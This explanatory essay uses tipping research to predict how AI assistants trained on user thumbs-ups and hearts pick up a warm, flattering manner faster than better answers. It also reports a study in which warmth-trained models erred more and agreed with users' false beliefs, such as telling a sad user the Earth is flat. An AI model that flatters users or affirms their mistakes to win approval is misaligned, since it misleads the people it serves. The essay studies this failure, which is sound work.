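# What tipping research predicts about AI assistants trained on user approval

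## Tips, user approval and how each rewards behaviour

A tip is a voluntary sum that a customer gives a service worker on top of the price. In American table-service restaurants, customers choose the amount at the end of the meal, after the server has done the work. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied which server behaviours make tips larger and how closely tips follow the quality of the service.

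Some artificial intelligence (AI) assistants now learn from a reward much like a tip. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. In both cases, the person served gives the reward and may be a poor judge of the work. Tipping research therefore yields predictions about the habits such assistants will pick up, which can be checked against experiments on assistants up to late 2026.

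### How tipping works in American restaurants

Most studies measure the tip percentage, which is the tip divided by the bill. The customary tip is 15 to 20 per cent, a range that Norris, Taylor and Taylor (2023), in *Just the tip*, date to the mid-1980s. Actual tips are near the top of that range. Toast, a payment company that handles card and digital transactions for roughly 180,000 restaurant locations, reports in *Average Restaurant Tip Percentages & Tipping Trends in the U.S.* (2026) that tips at full-service restaurants averaged 19.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The average stayed between 19.1 and 19.4 per cent over the previous two years.

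People say they tip less than Toast's figures suggest. In Pew Research Center's *Tipping Culture in America*, a survey of 11,945 adults in August 2023, 57 per cent said they would tip 15 per cent or less for an average sit-down meal. Part of the gap probably arises because Toast counts only payments where the guest added a tip by card or phone, which excludes cash and empty tip lines.

Almost all diners tip, although no rule requires it and the server cannot take the meal back. Lynn (2003), in *Tip Levels and Service*, a review of the research for restaurant managers, cites a figure of 98 per cent. In the Pew survey, 92 per cent of people who eat at sit-down restaurants said they always or often tip there. Asked whether tipping is a choice or an obligation, 21 per cent called it more of a choice, 29 per cent called it more of an obligation, and about half said it depends on the situation.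 The quality of service was a major factor in whether and how much they tip for 77 per cent, although actual tips are much more weakly related to service than that answer suggests.

Tips make up a large share of servers' pay. Jeff Nezaj, a researcher at the payroll company ADP, analysed the pay of almost 100,000 hourly workers at full-service restaurants. In *The shrinking value of tips*, he reports that base wages made up 43 per cent of their pay in September 2024, which leaves about 57 per cent for tips. The tipped share was 76 per cent in Boston and 81 per cent in Washington, D.C.

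The law helps keep the share high. Under federal rules (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), an employer may pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour in cash if tips bring the total up to the minimum wage of $7.25. The $5.12 difference is called the tip credit, and the employer must make up any shortfall. Texas, Georgia and more than a dozen other states keep the $2.13 floor. Seven states, including California and Washington, require employers to pay the full state minimum wage before tips.

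### Why an owner lets the customer pay

A restaurant owner wants good service but cannot watch every table. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do a job but cannot observe well enough how the agent does it. George Banks and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to restaurants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Tipping Compensation Practices*. The owner is the principal and the server is the agent. The customer, who sees much of what the owner misses, monitors the server and provides a good part of the server's pay.

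Lynn reports that many managers rely on tips as the main incentive for good service, and that some use tip averages to measure servers' performance. According to Lynn, one of managers' most common objections to an automatic service charge is that it removes this incentive.

Tipping only works if customers can tell good service from bad and then pay accordingly, and neither is certain. A diner notices an empty glass, but may not know whether the server or the kitchen caused a forty-minute wait. Several of the servers Norris and colleagues interviewed complained that they lose money when food arrives cold, though they did not cook it.

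Even customers who judge service well tip for what they want, which is not always what the owner wants. After a mistake with the food, some of the same servers would give the table free fries or soup without permission to save the tip, though they knew the company regarded this as theft and could fire them for it. An owner who lets customers decide the reward gets servers who work for the customers' goodwill, and has to hope that earning it mostly means giving good service.

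### How developers train an assistant on approval

An assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers next train it on examples of good answers. The stage after that resembles tipping. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses and rates them. It then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

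The rating can come from several places, and one of them is people's approval. Training on approval usually takes three steps.

The developer first collects judgements. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same question, or a user reacts to a single answer with a thumbs-up or a heart. An approval signal is a recorded judgement of either kind from a user.

Next the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. This is the reward model, and training needs one because no crowd of people could rate every answer that the assistant tries out along the way. For choices between two answers, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the formula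 puts the chance that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. An answer one point ahead should win about 73 per cent of the time, and one three points ahead about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. For single reactions, the reward model only has to estimate how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up or a heart.

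In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more of the kind of answer that scores well. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some methods leave out the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the recorded preferences. This difference matters little for the comparison with tipping, because people's approval shapes the result either way.

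Whether the last step makes a habit more or less common depends on how highly the answers that show it score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising a user who needs correction or qualification, increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model already produces. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it is not, and the model writes a hundred answers, thirty of which go along with the mistake. If twelve of the twenty best-scoring answers are among those thirty, training towards the top twenty pushes the share of agreeing answers from 30 per cent up towards 60. If only two are, the same training pushes the share down towards 10.

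### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Two quite different groups supply the judgements. In the traditional form of the method, paid annotators compare answers according to written guidelines. An annotator did not ask the question and will not act on the answer, and so is somewhat like a mystery shopper, whom a restaurant chain pays to visit and grade its service.

The ordinary user is much more like the tipping customer, because users ask out of some need and react on the spot, if at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argue for learning from these reactions because annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. They also concede that the reactions make poor training data, since each is only a yes or no, some are given in bad faith, and they are very rare (about one message in a thousand received a heart).

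Predictions from tipping should therefore hold best where users' own reactions enter the training, and less well where annotators supply all the feedback. In practice developers mix the two. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a company statement from April 2025, confirms that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to help shape its models, but OpenAI also considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules of behaviour. Assistants can therefore be approval-trained to different degrees, where an approval-trained assistant is a language model whose training rewards answers that users are likely to approve of. Servers' pay is also mixed, since they earn tips and a base wage, which corresponds to the other rewards in an assistant's training.

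### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The parts line up as follows.

| In the restaurant | With an assistant | Part in the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer | Wants good work and cannot check all of it |
| Server | Assistant | Does the work |
| Customer | User | Receives the work and rewards it |
| Tip | Approval signal | The reward |

A developer can in principle store every conversation, which no restaurant owner can do. But a transcript does not show whether the advice in it was sound, so the developer still relies on the user's opinion. The user is often less able to judge quality than a diner. Anyone can tell that a soup is cold, but people who ask an assistant about a tax rule usually do so because they do not know it.

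The biggest difference is that servers choose their tactics knowingly. The twenty servers Norris and colleagues interviewed described paying compliments, steering guests towards more expensive dishes and reading a table's mood as people sit down. One liked regulars because with them there was no need for "putting on the show as you do for everyone else". The sample was small and the lead author recruited it starting from acquaintances, so it is weak evidence of how common each tactic is. In an assistant, training selects whatever scored well, so a flattering manner can spread through its answers even if nothing in the model amounts to wanting to please.

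Tipping also follows a strong norm, which clicking lacks. Nearly every diner pays close to the customary percentage whatever the server does, so a server's manner can only shift the tip around that level. Users feel no similar obligation to click a heart on a chatbot's answer. The few who do are those the answer moved to react, and the developer infers everyone else's taste from them. A charming manner, which changes tips by a few percentage points, could therefore have a larger effect on clicks, relative to the starting rate.

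### Five routes to a higher tip

It would be natural to assume that whatever raises tips must have improved the service. Lynn describes a man in the restaurant trade who assumed just that: he wanted to teach servers the tip-raising behaviours because larger tips would mean more satisfied customers. Lynn's answer is that he was wrong, because a behaviour can work on the tip in several ways and most of them bypass the service. The review describes five:

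- The behaviour makes the service better, or at least makes the customer rate it better. Touching a customer briefly on the hand or shoulder raises ratings of the service, for instance.
- It makes the customer like the server. Squatting down beside the table makes a server seem friendlier, and people are reluctant to disappoint someone friendly.
- It puts the customer in a good mood, and people in a good mood are more generous. Smiling works like this, and so does a forecast of sunny weather.
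- It leaves the customer feeling obliged to repay something, as a piece of candy with the bill does.
- It makes the bill larger. Since people tip by percentage, a dessert or a bottle of wine brings in more money even if the tip percentage stays exactly where it was.

One behaviour can work through more than one route. When a server touches a customer, the server seems friendlier and the customer rates the service higher. But that rating is the customer's opinion, and liking the server may have influenced it. A higher rating from the person served therefore doesn't show which route was at work.

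The routes matter for assistants because the reward model is trained on users' approval but not on their reasons for it. Liking and good mood carry over fairly easily to a chat window because words alone can produce them. Obligation may not carry over as well, and the larger bill has no obvious counterpart when the user pays a flat fee or nothing.

The prediction in each case below is based on one or more of these routes. Training should produce more of any behaviour that earns approval, whatever the route. Users should be better off if the behaviour earns approval by making the answer better, but their results need not improve if it earns approval another way. A tip-seeking style is a manner that raises approval without improving the result for the person served.

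## How closely tips follow the quality of service

Only one of the five routes to a higher tip involves better service. To measure how strong that route is, researchers have checked whether diners who rate the service highly also leave larger tips. They usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r were 1, tip percentages would rise in perfect step with the ratings, and if it were 0, the ratings wouldn't help predict the tip. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in tips that is associated with the ratings, so even a correlation of .5 leaves three quarters of the variation to other causes.

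In restaurants the correlation is far below .5. How far below seems to depend on who judges the service.

### Diners' ratings and diners' tips

Lynn pooled 14 studies of 2,645 dining parties at 21 American restaurants and found an average correlation of .11 between service ratings and tip percentages. Service ratings accounted for a little over 1 per cent of the variation in tips. Tips rose with the ratings, but they varied so much among tables that gave the same rating that the rise was hard to see.

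Three later studies each tested a reason why that figure might be too low. One possible reason was that the 21 restaurants were unusual, but exit surveys of 1,393 parties at 39 Houston restaurants gave an even lower correlation of .07. Each extra point on a five-point service scale went with a tip about 1.5 percentage points higher, or 75 cents more on a $50 bill.

The rating scale was another possible reason, because diners crowd towards the top of a one-to-five scale, which could hide real differences in service. At four restaurants in Ithaca, New York, researchers gave about half of 396 parties a scale with no upper limit, on which diners wrote more Ls the more they liked the service, or more Ds the more they disliked it. These ratings spread out as intended, but their correlation with tips was .16, compared with .19 for the ordinary scale.

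One remaining explanation for the weak link was that American diners know servers earn little and might feel obliged to tip decently even after poor service. That pressure should be weaker in Hong Kong, where the correlation between service quality and tips was .06 across 342 parties at 16 restaurants. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .17. The result therefore cannot show whether the link is weaker in Hong Kong than in America, but a strong link there is very unlikely.

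More recent figures are a little higher. In Speaking of Psychology's *Tip or skip?* (2026), a podcast interview, Lynn said that customers' own ratings of the service explain about 4 per cent of the differences in tips. Modern Restaurant Management's *The Science Behind Gratuities*, an interview about Lynn's new book, gives 5 per cent for diners at the same restaurant. Those shares correspond to correlations of .20 and .22. Both figures seem to summarise earlier research. Lynn's *Tipping Bibliography* lists papers from 2024 and 2025 on weekends, the pandemic and national customs, but none with a title that suggests a new measurement of the link between tips and service.

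The economist John List and three co-authors found a similar result on a much larger scale when they analysed 40 million UberX trips from August and September 2017. List had thought that adding tips might improve the service, but found that its quality "isn't very predictive of the tip" (Route Fifty, 2019).

### When someone else judges the service

In most of these restaurant studies the same person supplied both the rating and the tip, so the two may be correlated for reasons other than the quality of service. A diner who arrives in a good mood may tip generously and rate the service highly. A diner who has just left 10 per cent may mark the service down to justify the tip to the interviewer. Suppose mood correlates at .4 with the rating and at .4 with the tip. Even if the server's work had no effect on either, mood alone would then produce a correlation of .4 × .4 = .16 between them, which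 is as large as several of the correlations above.

In a meta-analysis of 74 samples and 12,271 people, Banks and colleagues found an overall correlation of .22 between tips and service quality. It fell to .15 when they removed outlying samples. The correlation was .26 when customers rated the service and .00 when others did.

The .00 for "others" comes from five samples that used servers' own perceptions of their service. Servers are not neutral about their own work, and they may notice different things from the diner, such as how hard they had to work for a difficult table. The .00 shows that servers' views of their service did not correlate with their tips. It does not show how tips relate to the judgments of an outside rater, someone who judges the service but did not leave the tip.

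Lynn has some evidence of that sort, from comparisons of whole restaurants and of individual servers. One table's tip also depends on the diner's habits and luck, but averaging over hundreds of tables should cancel out much of that and make the link with service clearer.

| What the study compared | Who judged, and what | Correlation with average tip |
|---|---|---|
| 47 servers | The servers, their own service ability | .27 |
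| 130 servers in one chain | The servers, their own attitude to guests | .14 |
| 96 restaurants in a second chain | Customers, their satisfaction | .14 |
| The same 96 restaurants | Managers, the staff's capabilities | .16 |
| 59 restaurants in the first chain | Mystery shoppers, the dining experience | −.05 |

The link hardly becomes clearer. The highest figure, .27, is adjusted for sales and other differences between the servers, but it depends on the servers' ratings of themselves. None of the other four figures is large enough to rule out chance.

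The correlation of −.05 between mystery shoppers' scores and tips is the closest thing here to an independent check, but with only 59 restaurants, a true correlation anywhere from about −.30 to .21 would fit the data. The shoppers graded the whole dining experience, so a slow kitchen could have lowered their scores. Branches of one chain also train their staff in much the same way, which leaves few differences in service for tips to reflect. The result doesn't support the idea that tips track service as outsiders see it, but the study could easily have missed a modest link.

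Tips correlate with diners' own ratings of the service at roughly .1 to .25. Some unknown part of that correlation comes from moods and habits that affect both the rating and the tip. Nobody has a good estimate of how closely tips follow independent judgements of the service.

### How strong an incentive this leaves

Lynn concludes that managers should stop relying on tips to motivate good service and instead judge servers by customer surveys and mystery shoppers. Banks and colleagues give reasons to be less dismissive. They found that service predicted tips better than food quality, party size or how often the customer visited. They also found that the correlation between service and tips, around .2, was comparable to the one between pay and performance in other jobs that reward results. Rejecting tipping because that correlation is too weak would therefore mean rejecting many bonus schemes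 as well.

The incentive to give better service may also be stronger than r = .11 suggests, because the correlation describes how well service predicts the tip at one table, while a server's income adds up many tables. A server with $1,000 of sales in an evening would earn about $190 in tips at 19 per cent. At the Houston rate, one more rating point at every table would add $15, or roughly 8 per cent more in tips, if better service causes the difference.

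A server would struggle to notice a small difference in tips between well-served and ordinary tables. Suppose tip percentages at a restaurant typically fall about six points above or below the average. To tell a difference of 1.5 points from luck, the server would need to compare around 130 well-served tables with 130 ordinary ones, and few servers keep that kind of record. But a developer who collects millions of reactions to an AI assistant can detect very small differences in approval and train the assistant to follow them, whether they come from the substance of an answer or from its manner.

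### Why a thank-you note can match better service

Lynn tells managers that service has only a weak effect on tips, but he also recommends small tactics, such as writing a note on the bill, that raise tips by a similar amount. This advice seems inconsistent because it treats two or three percentage points as too few to matter for service but enough to justify the tactics.

Writing "Thank You" on the back of the bill raised the average tip from 16 to 18 per cent. Lynn estimates that improving the service from average or above average to excellent raises tips by about as much. But he argues that any server can write the note in a few seconds, at every table, and be confident that it will help, whereas improving the service is hard work and may fail.

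By his figures, a server who has twenty tables with $50 bills in the same $1,000 evening would earn more by writing notes than by improving the service. Twenty notes take a couple of minutes and bring in an extra $20. Raising the service by one full rating point at all twenty tables would bring in $15. The attempt may fail at some tables because the kitchen is slow, the dining room is full, or the diners don't notice the effort. If it works at half the tables, it brings in $7.50 for a whole evening of extra attention.

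The comparison is a little unfair to service. Researchers tested the note in an experiment, which can show cause, while the service figure comes from surveys. Good servers may also get better tips for reasons that a one-to-five rating misses. But writing a note takes so much less effort than improving service that correcting for these problems would not change the server's choice.

The note's effect can also be expressed as a correlation. If half the tables get a note, and tips again vary by about six points, a two-point effect amounts to a correlation of roughly .16 between getting a note and the tip percentage. So a two-word message predicts the tip about as well as the overall quality of the service does. The tactics seemed to matter much more than service mainly because researchers reported the effects of tactics as percentage gains and the effect of service as a correlation.

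An assistant does not get tired, so effort cannot be its reason to favour manner over substance, but certainty still can be. A friendly opening fits any answer, so some of the answers the assistant tries out in training will have one, and training can select for it based on approval. But none of those answers may be correct. If all four candidates contain the same error about a tax rule, choosing the most approved one can make the reply warmer but cannot remove the error.

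### What happens when approval selects the answers

The weak link between tips and service quality can be turned into a simple model of training. An assistant writes four answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one that users approve of most. Each answer also has a quality, which an outcome measure would reveal. An outcome measure, such as whether a program runs, shows whether the help worked without relying on the user's immediate opinion.

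Put approval and quality on a common scale, on which the average is 0 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1. Assume that the two are jointly normal. In practice this means that each follows a bell curve, and that average quality rises in a straight line as approval rises:

average quality of answers with approval a = r × a

The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The most approved of the four answers is therefore, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean in approval and 1.03 × r above it in quality, where r is the correlation between the two. If r is .15, as Banks and colleagues found for tips and service quality with outliers excluded, picking that answer raises approval by about one standard deviation and quality by about .15 standard deviations.

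The same formula works for any other trait of an answer. Suppose a style trait, such as warmth, correlates with approval at .4. This figure is an assumption. For comparison, six tactics, each as effective as the thank-you note and unrelated to the others, would together have a correlation of .40 with the tip. Real tactics overlap, so it might take more than six to reach that level.

| Correlation with approval | Source of the figure | Average gain in the trait from keeping the best of four | Chance that the more approved of two answers has more of the trait |
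|---|---|---|---|
| .00 | Banks and colleagues, servers' own perceptions | 0 | 50% |
| .11 | Lynn, pooled studies | .11 | 54% |
| .15 | Banks and colleagues, without outliers | .15 | 55% |
| .26 | Banks and colleagues, customers' ratings | .27 | 58% |
| .40 | Assumed style trait | .41 | 63% |

If users' approval correlates with quality at r = .15, they pick the better of two answers 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance, and the warmer one 63 per cent of the time. One round of selection raises the answers' quality by .15 and their warmth by .41.

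Warmth still rises more than quality when selection is stricter. The most approved of sixteen answers averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in approval, which raises quality by .26 standard deviations and warmth by .71. Repeating the selection widens the absolute gap. If the spread of answers and the correlations stayed the same, five rounds of best-of-four would raise quality by about .8 standard deviations and warmth by about 2.1. Those conditions would not hold for long, because answers become more alike as training goes on, but the early rounds should roughly follow this pattern.

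In this model, even a weak signal improves answers on average, provided r is above zero. But quality can still fall on some kinds of question if the correlation differs between them. Suppose approval correlates with quality at r = .2 on nine questions in ten. On the tenth, the user holds a mistaken belief and dislikes being corrected, and the correlation is −.3. The average correlation is still .15, but selection raises quality by about .2 on the first nine questions and lowers it by about .3 on the tenth. Sycophancy would grow on questions like the tenth, and a developer who looked only at average quality would see progress.

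Restaurant studies rarely check whether the link between tips and service differs among groups of diners. They report one correlation for all diners, and a figure of .11 could combine tables where tips rose closely with service quality and others where tips fell as service improved.

### From tips to clicks

Restaurant figures may be a poor guide here, because most of what decides a tip has no equivalent when users rate a chatbot's answer. In Speaking of Psychology, Lynn says that the size of the bill explains about 70 per cent of the differences in tips, because nearly everyone follows the norm of paying a percentage. Everything else, including service, accounts for the remaining 30 per cent. Service may look unimportant only because the norm leaves so little variation for it to explain. If so, a user's click of approval, which no norm governs, could follow quality much more closely.

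Bill size explains differences in dollar tips, but the correlations in Lynn's review use the tip as a percentage of the bill, which mostly removes that effect. The podcast does not make clear whether its 4 per cent for service refers to dollars or percentages. On the reading most favourable to service, service ratings explain 4 of the 30 percentage points of variation that bill size leaves unexplained. That is 13 per cent of the remainder, or a correlation of about .37. Studies of tip percentages found much lower correlations, so this reading is probably wrong.

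The norm itself is a better objection, because some diners follow it whatever the service, which weakens the correlation. Lynn says he routinely leaves 18 per cent in restaurants, partly because interviewers ask about his own tipping. If half of all diners tip by habit like this, an overall correlation of .15 means .30 among the half who do respond to service. A norm that only squeezed tips closer together would not weaken the correlation. If every diner's departure from 18 per cent shrank to a third of its size, diners would still tip more for good service than for bad, and r would be unchanged.

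Clicks do not have this problem, because people who never react leave no click to count. But a heart is either there or not, so it carries less information than a tip, which can be 14, 17 or 25 per cent. If half of all answers received a heart, a correlation of .15 would drop to about .12. If only the most pleasing answer in a thousand received one, which is about how often Han and colleagues saw hearts, it would drop to about .016. Pooling many clicks recovers much of the lost information, but the resulting correlation can't be calculated from restaurant data.

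The objection is right about the number. The correlation of .15 between tips and the quality of service is no reason to expect the same correlation between users' approval and the quality of answers. The correlation for approval could be higher or lower, and it has to be measured.

The imbalance between manner and quality is much more robust. Habitual tippers who leave the same percentage whatever the service also leave it however warm the server is, so if they halve the correlation between tips and service quality, they also halve the correlation between tips and warmth. Reducing a graded reaction to a heart or no heart shrinks both correlations by the same factor, as does random noise in people's moods. In the model, the gain in warmth was 2.7 times the gain in quality, and it remains 2.7 times after any of these changes. A reward model that averages out the noise makes both correlations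 larger but leaves their ratio unchanged.

The 2.7 depends on the assumed .4, so the restaurant data support only its direction. Lynn says in Speaking of Psychology that after bill size, the rapport between server and customer is the largest influence on tips. Rapport behaviour, which is anything a server or an assistant does to be liked, therefore seems to affect tips more than the quality of the service does. Quality was also a poor predictor of tips on the Uber trips, where tipping in the app was new in the summer of 2017, which suggests that the weak link with quality does not require a long-established custom.

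Users are often less able than diners to judge the quality of the work, but they can tell at once whether a reply was pleasant. Not knowing the subject weakens the correlation between approval and quality, but not the correlation between approval and warmth. Training on approval should therefore change an assistant's manner faster than its results, and the difference should be largest on questions whose answers users cannot check.

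## Smiles, touch and jokes, and the warm tone of assistants

A server's smile does not change the food, so if a bigger smile brings a bigger tip, the food cannot be the reason. Since the 1970s, researchers have had servers change one friendly gesture at a time and compared the tips. The figures below come from Lynn's review.

| Behaviour | Tip without it | Tip with it | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
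| Large, open-mouthed smile | 20 cents | 48 cents | None evident |
| Brief touch on the hand or shoulder | 12% | 17% | Customers rated it higher |
| Squatting by the table (waiter) | 15% | 18% | None evident |
| Squatting by the table (waitress) | 12% | 15% | None evident |
| Happy face on the bill (waiter) | 21% | 18% | None evident |
| Happy face on the bill (waitress) | 28% | 33% | None evident |
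| Card with a puzzle | 19% | 22% | A little entertainment |
| Card with a joke | 16%, from the 25% who tipped | 23%, from the 42% who tipped | A little entertainment |
| Sun drawn on the bill | 19%, from the 21% who tipped | 26%, from the 38% who tipped | None evident |
| Good-weather forecast on the bill | 18.7% | 22.2% | A little information, if true |

### What the servers did

Kathi Tidd and Joan Lockard ran the smile experiment in a Seattle cocktail lounge in the late 1970s, with 96 customers who were sitting alone, half of them men and half women. The waitress gave a large smile to a randomly chosen half of the customers and a small closed-mouth grin to the rest. The large smile more than doubled the average tip. Lynn expects a smaller effect in restaurants, where bills and tips are larger, and tells servers so in a booklet that the union ILWU Local 142 reprinted as *Proven techniques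 increase your tips*.

Touching and squatting both bring the server closer to the diner. A brief touch raised the average tip by five percentage points, and squatting raised it by three for both a waiter and a waitress. But Lynn says in 4Hoteliers, a trade news site, that some groups of customers will not appreciate a squatting server because they need more personal space.

Thank-you notes and smiles both raise tips. *Effect on restaurant tipping of male and female servers* combined the two by having a waiter and a waitress draw a smiling face on the backs of some bills and leave others blank. The waitress's average tip rose with the drawing, as the researchers expected, but the waiter's fell.

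In two experiments in New Jersey, waitresses tried to amuse or cheer their customers. In one, a waitress handed half her customers a card with a sentence on it and asked them to count the Fs. Most people miss the ones in the word "of", and the surprise raised tips by three percentage points. In the other, a waitress at a midscale Italian restaurant wrote on some bills that the weather was supposed to be really good the next day.

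The joke card and the drawn sun were tested in bars in France, where most customers left no tip. The joke was about a man who waits in the cold for his girlfriend and uses a thermometer to decide when to give up on her. The barman drew the sun on the bills of customers who had ordered an espresso, according to the abstract reprinted in Discover magazine (ncbi rofl, 2012, *Effect on tipping of barman drawing a sun*). Both tactics made customers more likely to tip and made the tips larger. Averaged over all customers, including those who left nothing, each raised the tip from about 4 per cent of the bill to about 10 per cent.

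None of these behaviours had any evident effect on the meal. Touch is the only one that came with higher service ratings, but the customers gave those ratings themselves. Only an outside rater could tell whether servers also gave better service to the customers they touched.

The joke cards and the weather forecast are harder to classify. Lynn notes that people go to restaurants for entertainment as well as food, so a joke is arguably part of the service. A forecast is useful if it is true. Lynn adds that managers should not encourage servers to lie about the weather, which servers may be tempted to do because customers tip before they can find out whether the forecast was right.

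### How far to trust the experiments

The smile, puzzle and forecast experiments each used a single waitress, and the happy-face experiment used one server of each sex. Adding more tables makes a lucky result less likely, but it does not show that the gesture would work for anyone else. For example, the happy-face experiment cannot show that the drawing suits women and not men. On blank bills the waitress already earned 28 per cent and the waiter 21, so the two differed in ways unrelated to the drawing, and with only one server of each sex there is no way to tell which difference mattered.

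The servers also knew which customers were getting the special treatment. A waitress who gives a customer the large smile may also come back sooner or chat longer, and the tip would then reflect all of that. Studies of drawings and messages on the bill are less prone to this problem, provided the server chooses which tables get one only at the end of the meal, when there is little time left to treat them differently.

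Lynn's table lists only one experiment for each of these behaviours. Tips rose in 17 of its 18 comparisons, which also cover other tactics such as giving candy. A list of ways to raise tips naturally consists of successes, so readers can't tell from it how many friendly gestures researchers tried without result. The table also mixes true experiments with quasi-experiments, which don't assign treatments at random.

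Luck is less of a worry. Tips vary by about six percentage points, so a waitress could distinguish the forecast's 3.5-point gain from luck with about 24 tables that got the forecast and 24 that didn't. She would need about 130 of each to detect the effect of one more point of rated service. A server could learn in a few evenings that a cheerful message raises tips, but might never learn that better service does too. Lynn's second booklet of tipping advice explains how servers can run such tests, and he has offered to analyse their data.

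### The French experiments and Guéguen's other papers

A further problem is that the lead author of both French experiments, Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing professor at the Université de Bretagne-Sud, has drawn years of criticism for his other work. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers, two researchers who look for errors in published data, released a critique of ten of his papers, describing implausible methods and inconsistent numbers. In a statement titled *Any research object with a strong and obvious series of inconsistencies* (2019), they stressed that they were making no specific allegation of fraud. His university cleared him of wrongdoing the same year.

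Several journals have since acted, in different ways:

- The *International Review of Social Psychology* commissioned an investigation of six papers. It found errors in all six and recommended retracting two. The editors, Darnon and Klein (2019), retracted none, partly because research standards had changed since publication, and issued expressions of concern about five.
- *Social Influence* decided to attach expressions of concern to four papers, one of them on touch and courtship, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024).
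- *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five papers in February 2025. As Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports, two of them tested whether a touch makes people more likely to agree to a request.

Brown also criticized a 2024 paper by Guéguen and three co-authors, in which children answered questions on a scale from one to seven. In a blog post, *A blast from the past* (2024), he reports that for two of the questions he could find no set of answers that would produce the published averages and spreads.

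None of the fifteen papers in these three cases is about tipping, but that is only mildly reassuring about the joke and the drawn sun. Brown told Retraction Watch that the problem affects "dozens of Guéguen's papers, perhaps even a hundred or more". Science's *Meet the ‘data thugs’ out to expose shoddy and questionable research* gives "blond waitresses get bigger tips" as an example of his findings, so tipping is part of the same body of work.

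Setting both French experiments aside is safest, even though they looked like the best guide to when users click to show approval. Most of the bar customers left no tip, just as most users never press a heart, and the experiments seemed to show that a little cheer can get a response from people who otherwise wouldn't give one. The remaining evidence comes from American customers who mostly tip anyway.

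The result for touch still stands despite the retraction of Guéguen's papers on it, because Lynn had already listed touching as a way to raise tips in 1996, years before those papers appeared. Apart from the waiter's happy face, the remaining restaurant results are gains of three to five percentage points. They come from very few servers, so the sizes are rough, but it would be surprising if friendliness had no effect on tips.

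### A warm tone, whether or not the answer is better

Training assistants on user approval should make their tone cheerful and warm, whether or not their answers improve. The effects of this tone should also depend on the user, much as the effect of a server squatting beside the table depends on how close the diner likes people to come.

A model that Meta trained to earn hearts became more cheerful, which is some direct evidence that training on user approval makes assistants warmer. Restaurants may be a misleading guide to how that warmth affects the answers. A friendlier server doesn't change the soup, because the kitchen makes it. But an assistant's tone and content are made of the same words, so changing one could easily disturb the other.

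In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested for both effects. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions.

The training started from about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. The researchers removed sexual and other unsuitable material and drew an even mix of factual, creative, technical, advice and other requests, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation of the user's feelings. They told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same.

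Five models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers: GPT-4o itself and four models of various sizes from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The retrained models scored warmer than the originals on an automatic measure, and human raters also found them warmer.

The models in this experiment learned warmth by imitation, without rewards from users. The experiment can therefore show the effect of warmth once a model has it, but not whether approval makes models warm. Imitation is the better method for studying that effect, because training on approval would have changed many other habits at the same time.

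### What happened to the answers

The researchers asked each model the same questions before and after the training. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and all had answers that could be checked. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

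The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four tasks showed an average rise of even 10 points on plain questions. The abstract's figures presumably describe particular models under the hardest conditions. A rise of 7.4 points is still serious, because the original models made so few mistakes on some tasks that the error rate rose by an average of 60 per cent from its starting level.

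The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions. Some additions expressed a feeling or an attitude toward the model, and others stated a false belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The warm models' extra errors varied a good deal with the addition.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
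| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and a feeling | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user who feels sad says that the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

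This fits the second half of the prediction, that the effects depend on the user, but it suggests that the first half was too mild. The tipping experiments gave reason to expect a warmer tone with no improvement in the answers, and here the answers got worse. Nobody has suggested a similar effect in restaurants, such as smiling waitresses bringing the wrong dish more often.

### Whether warmth was to blame

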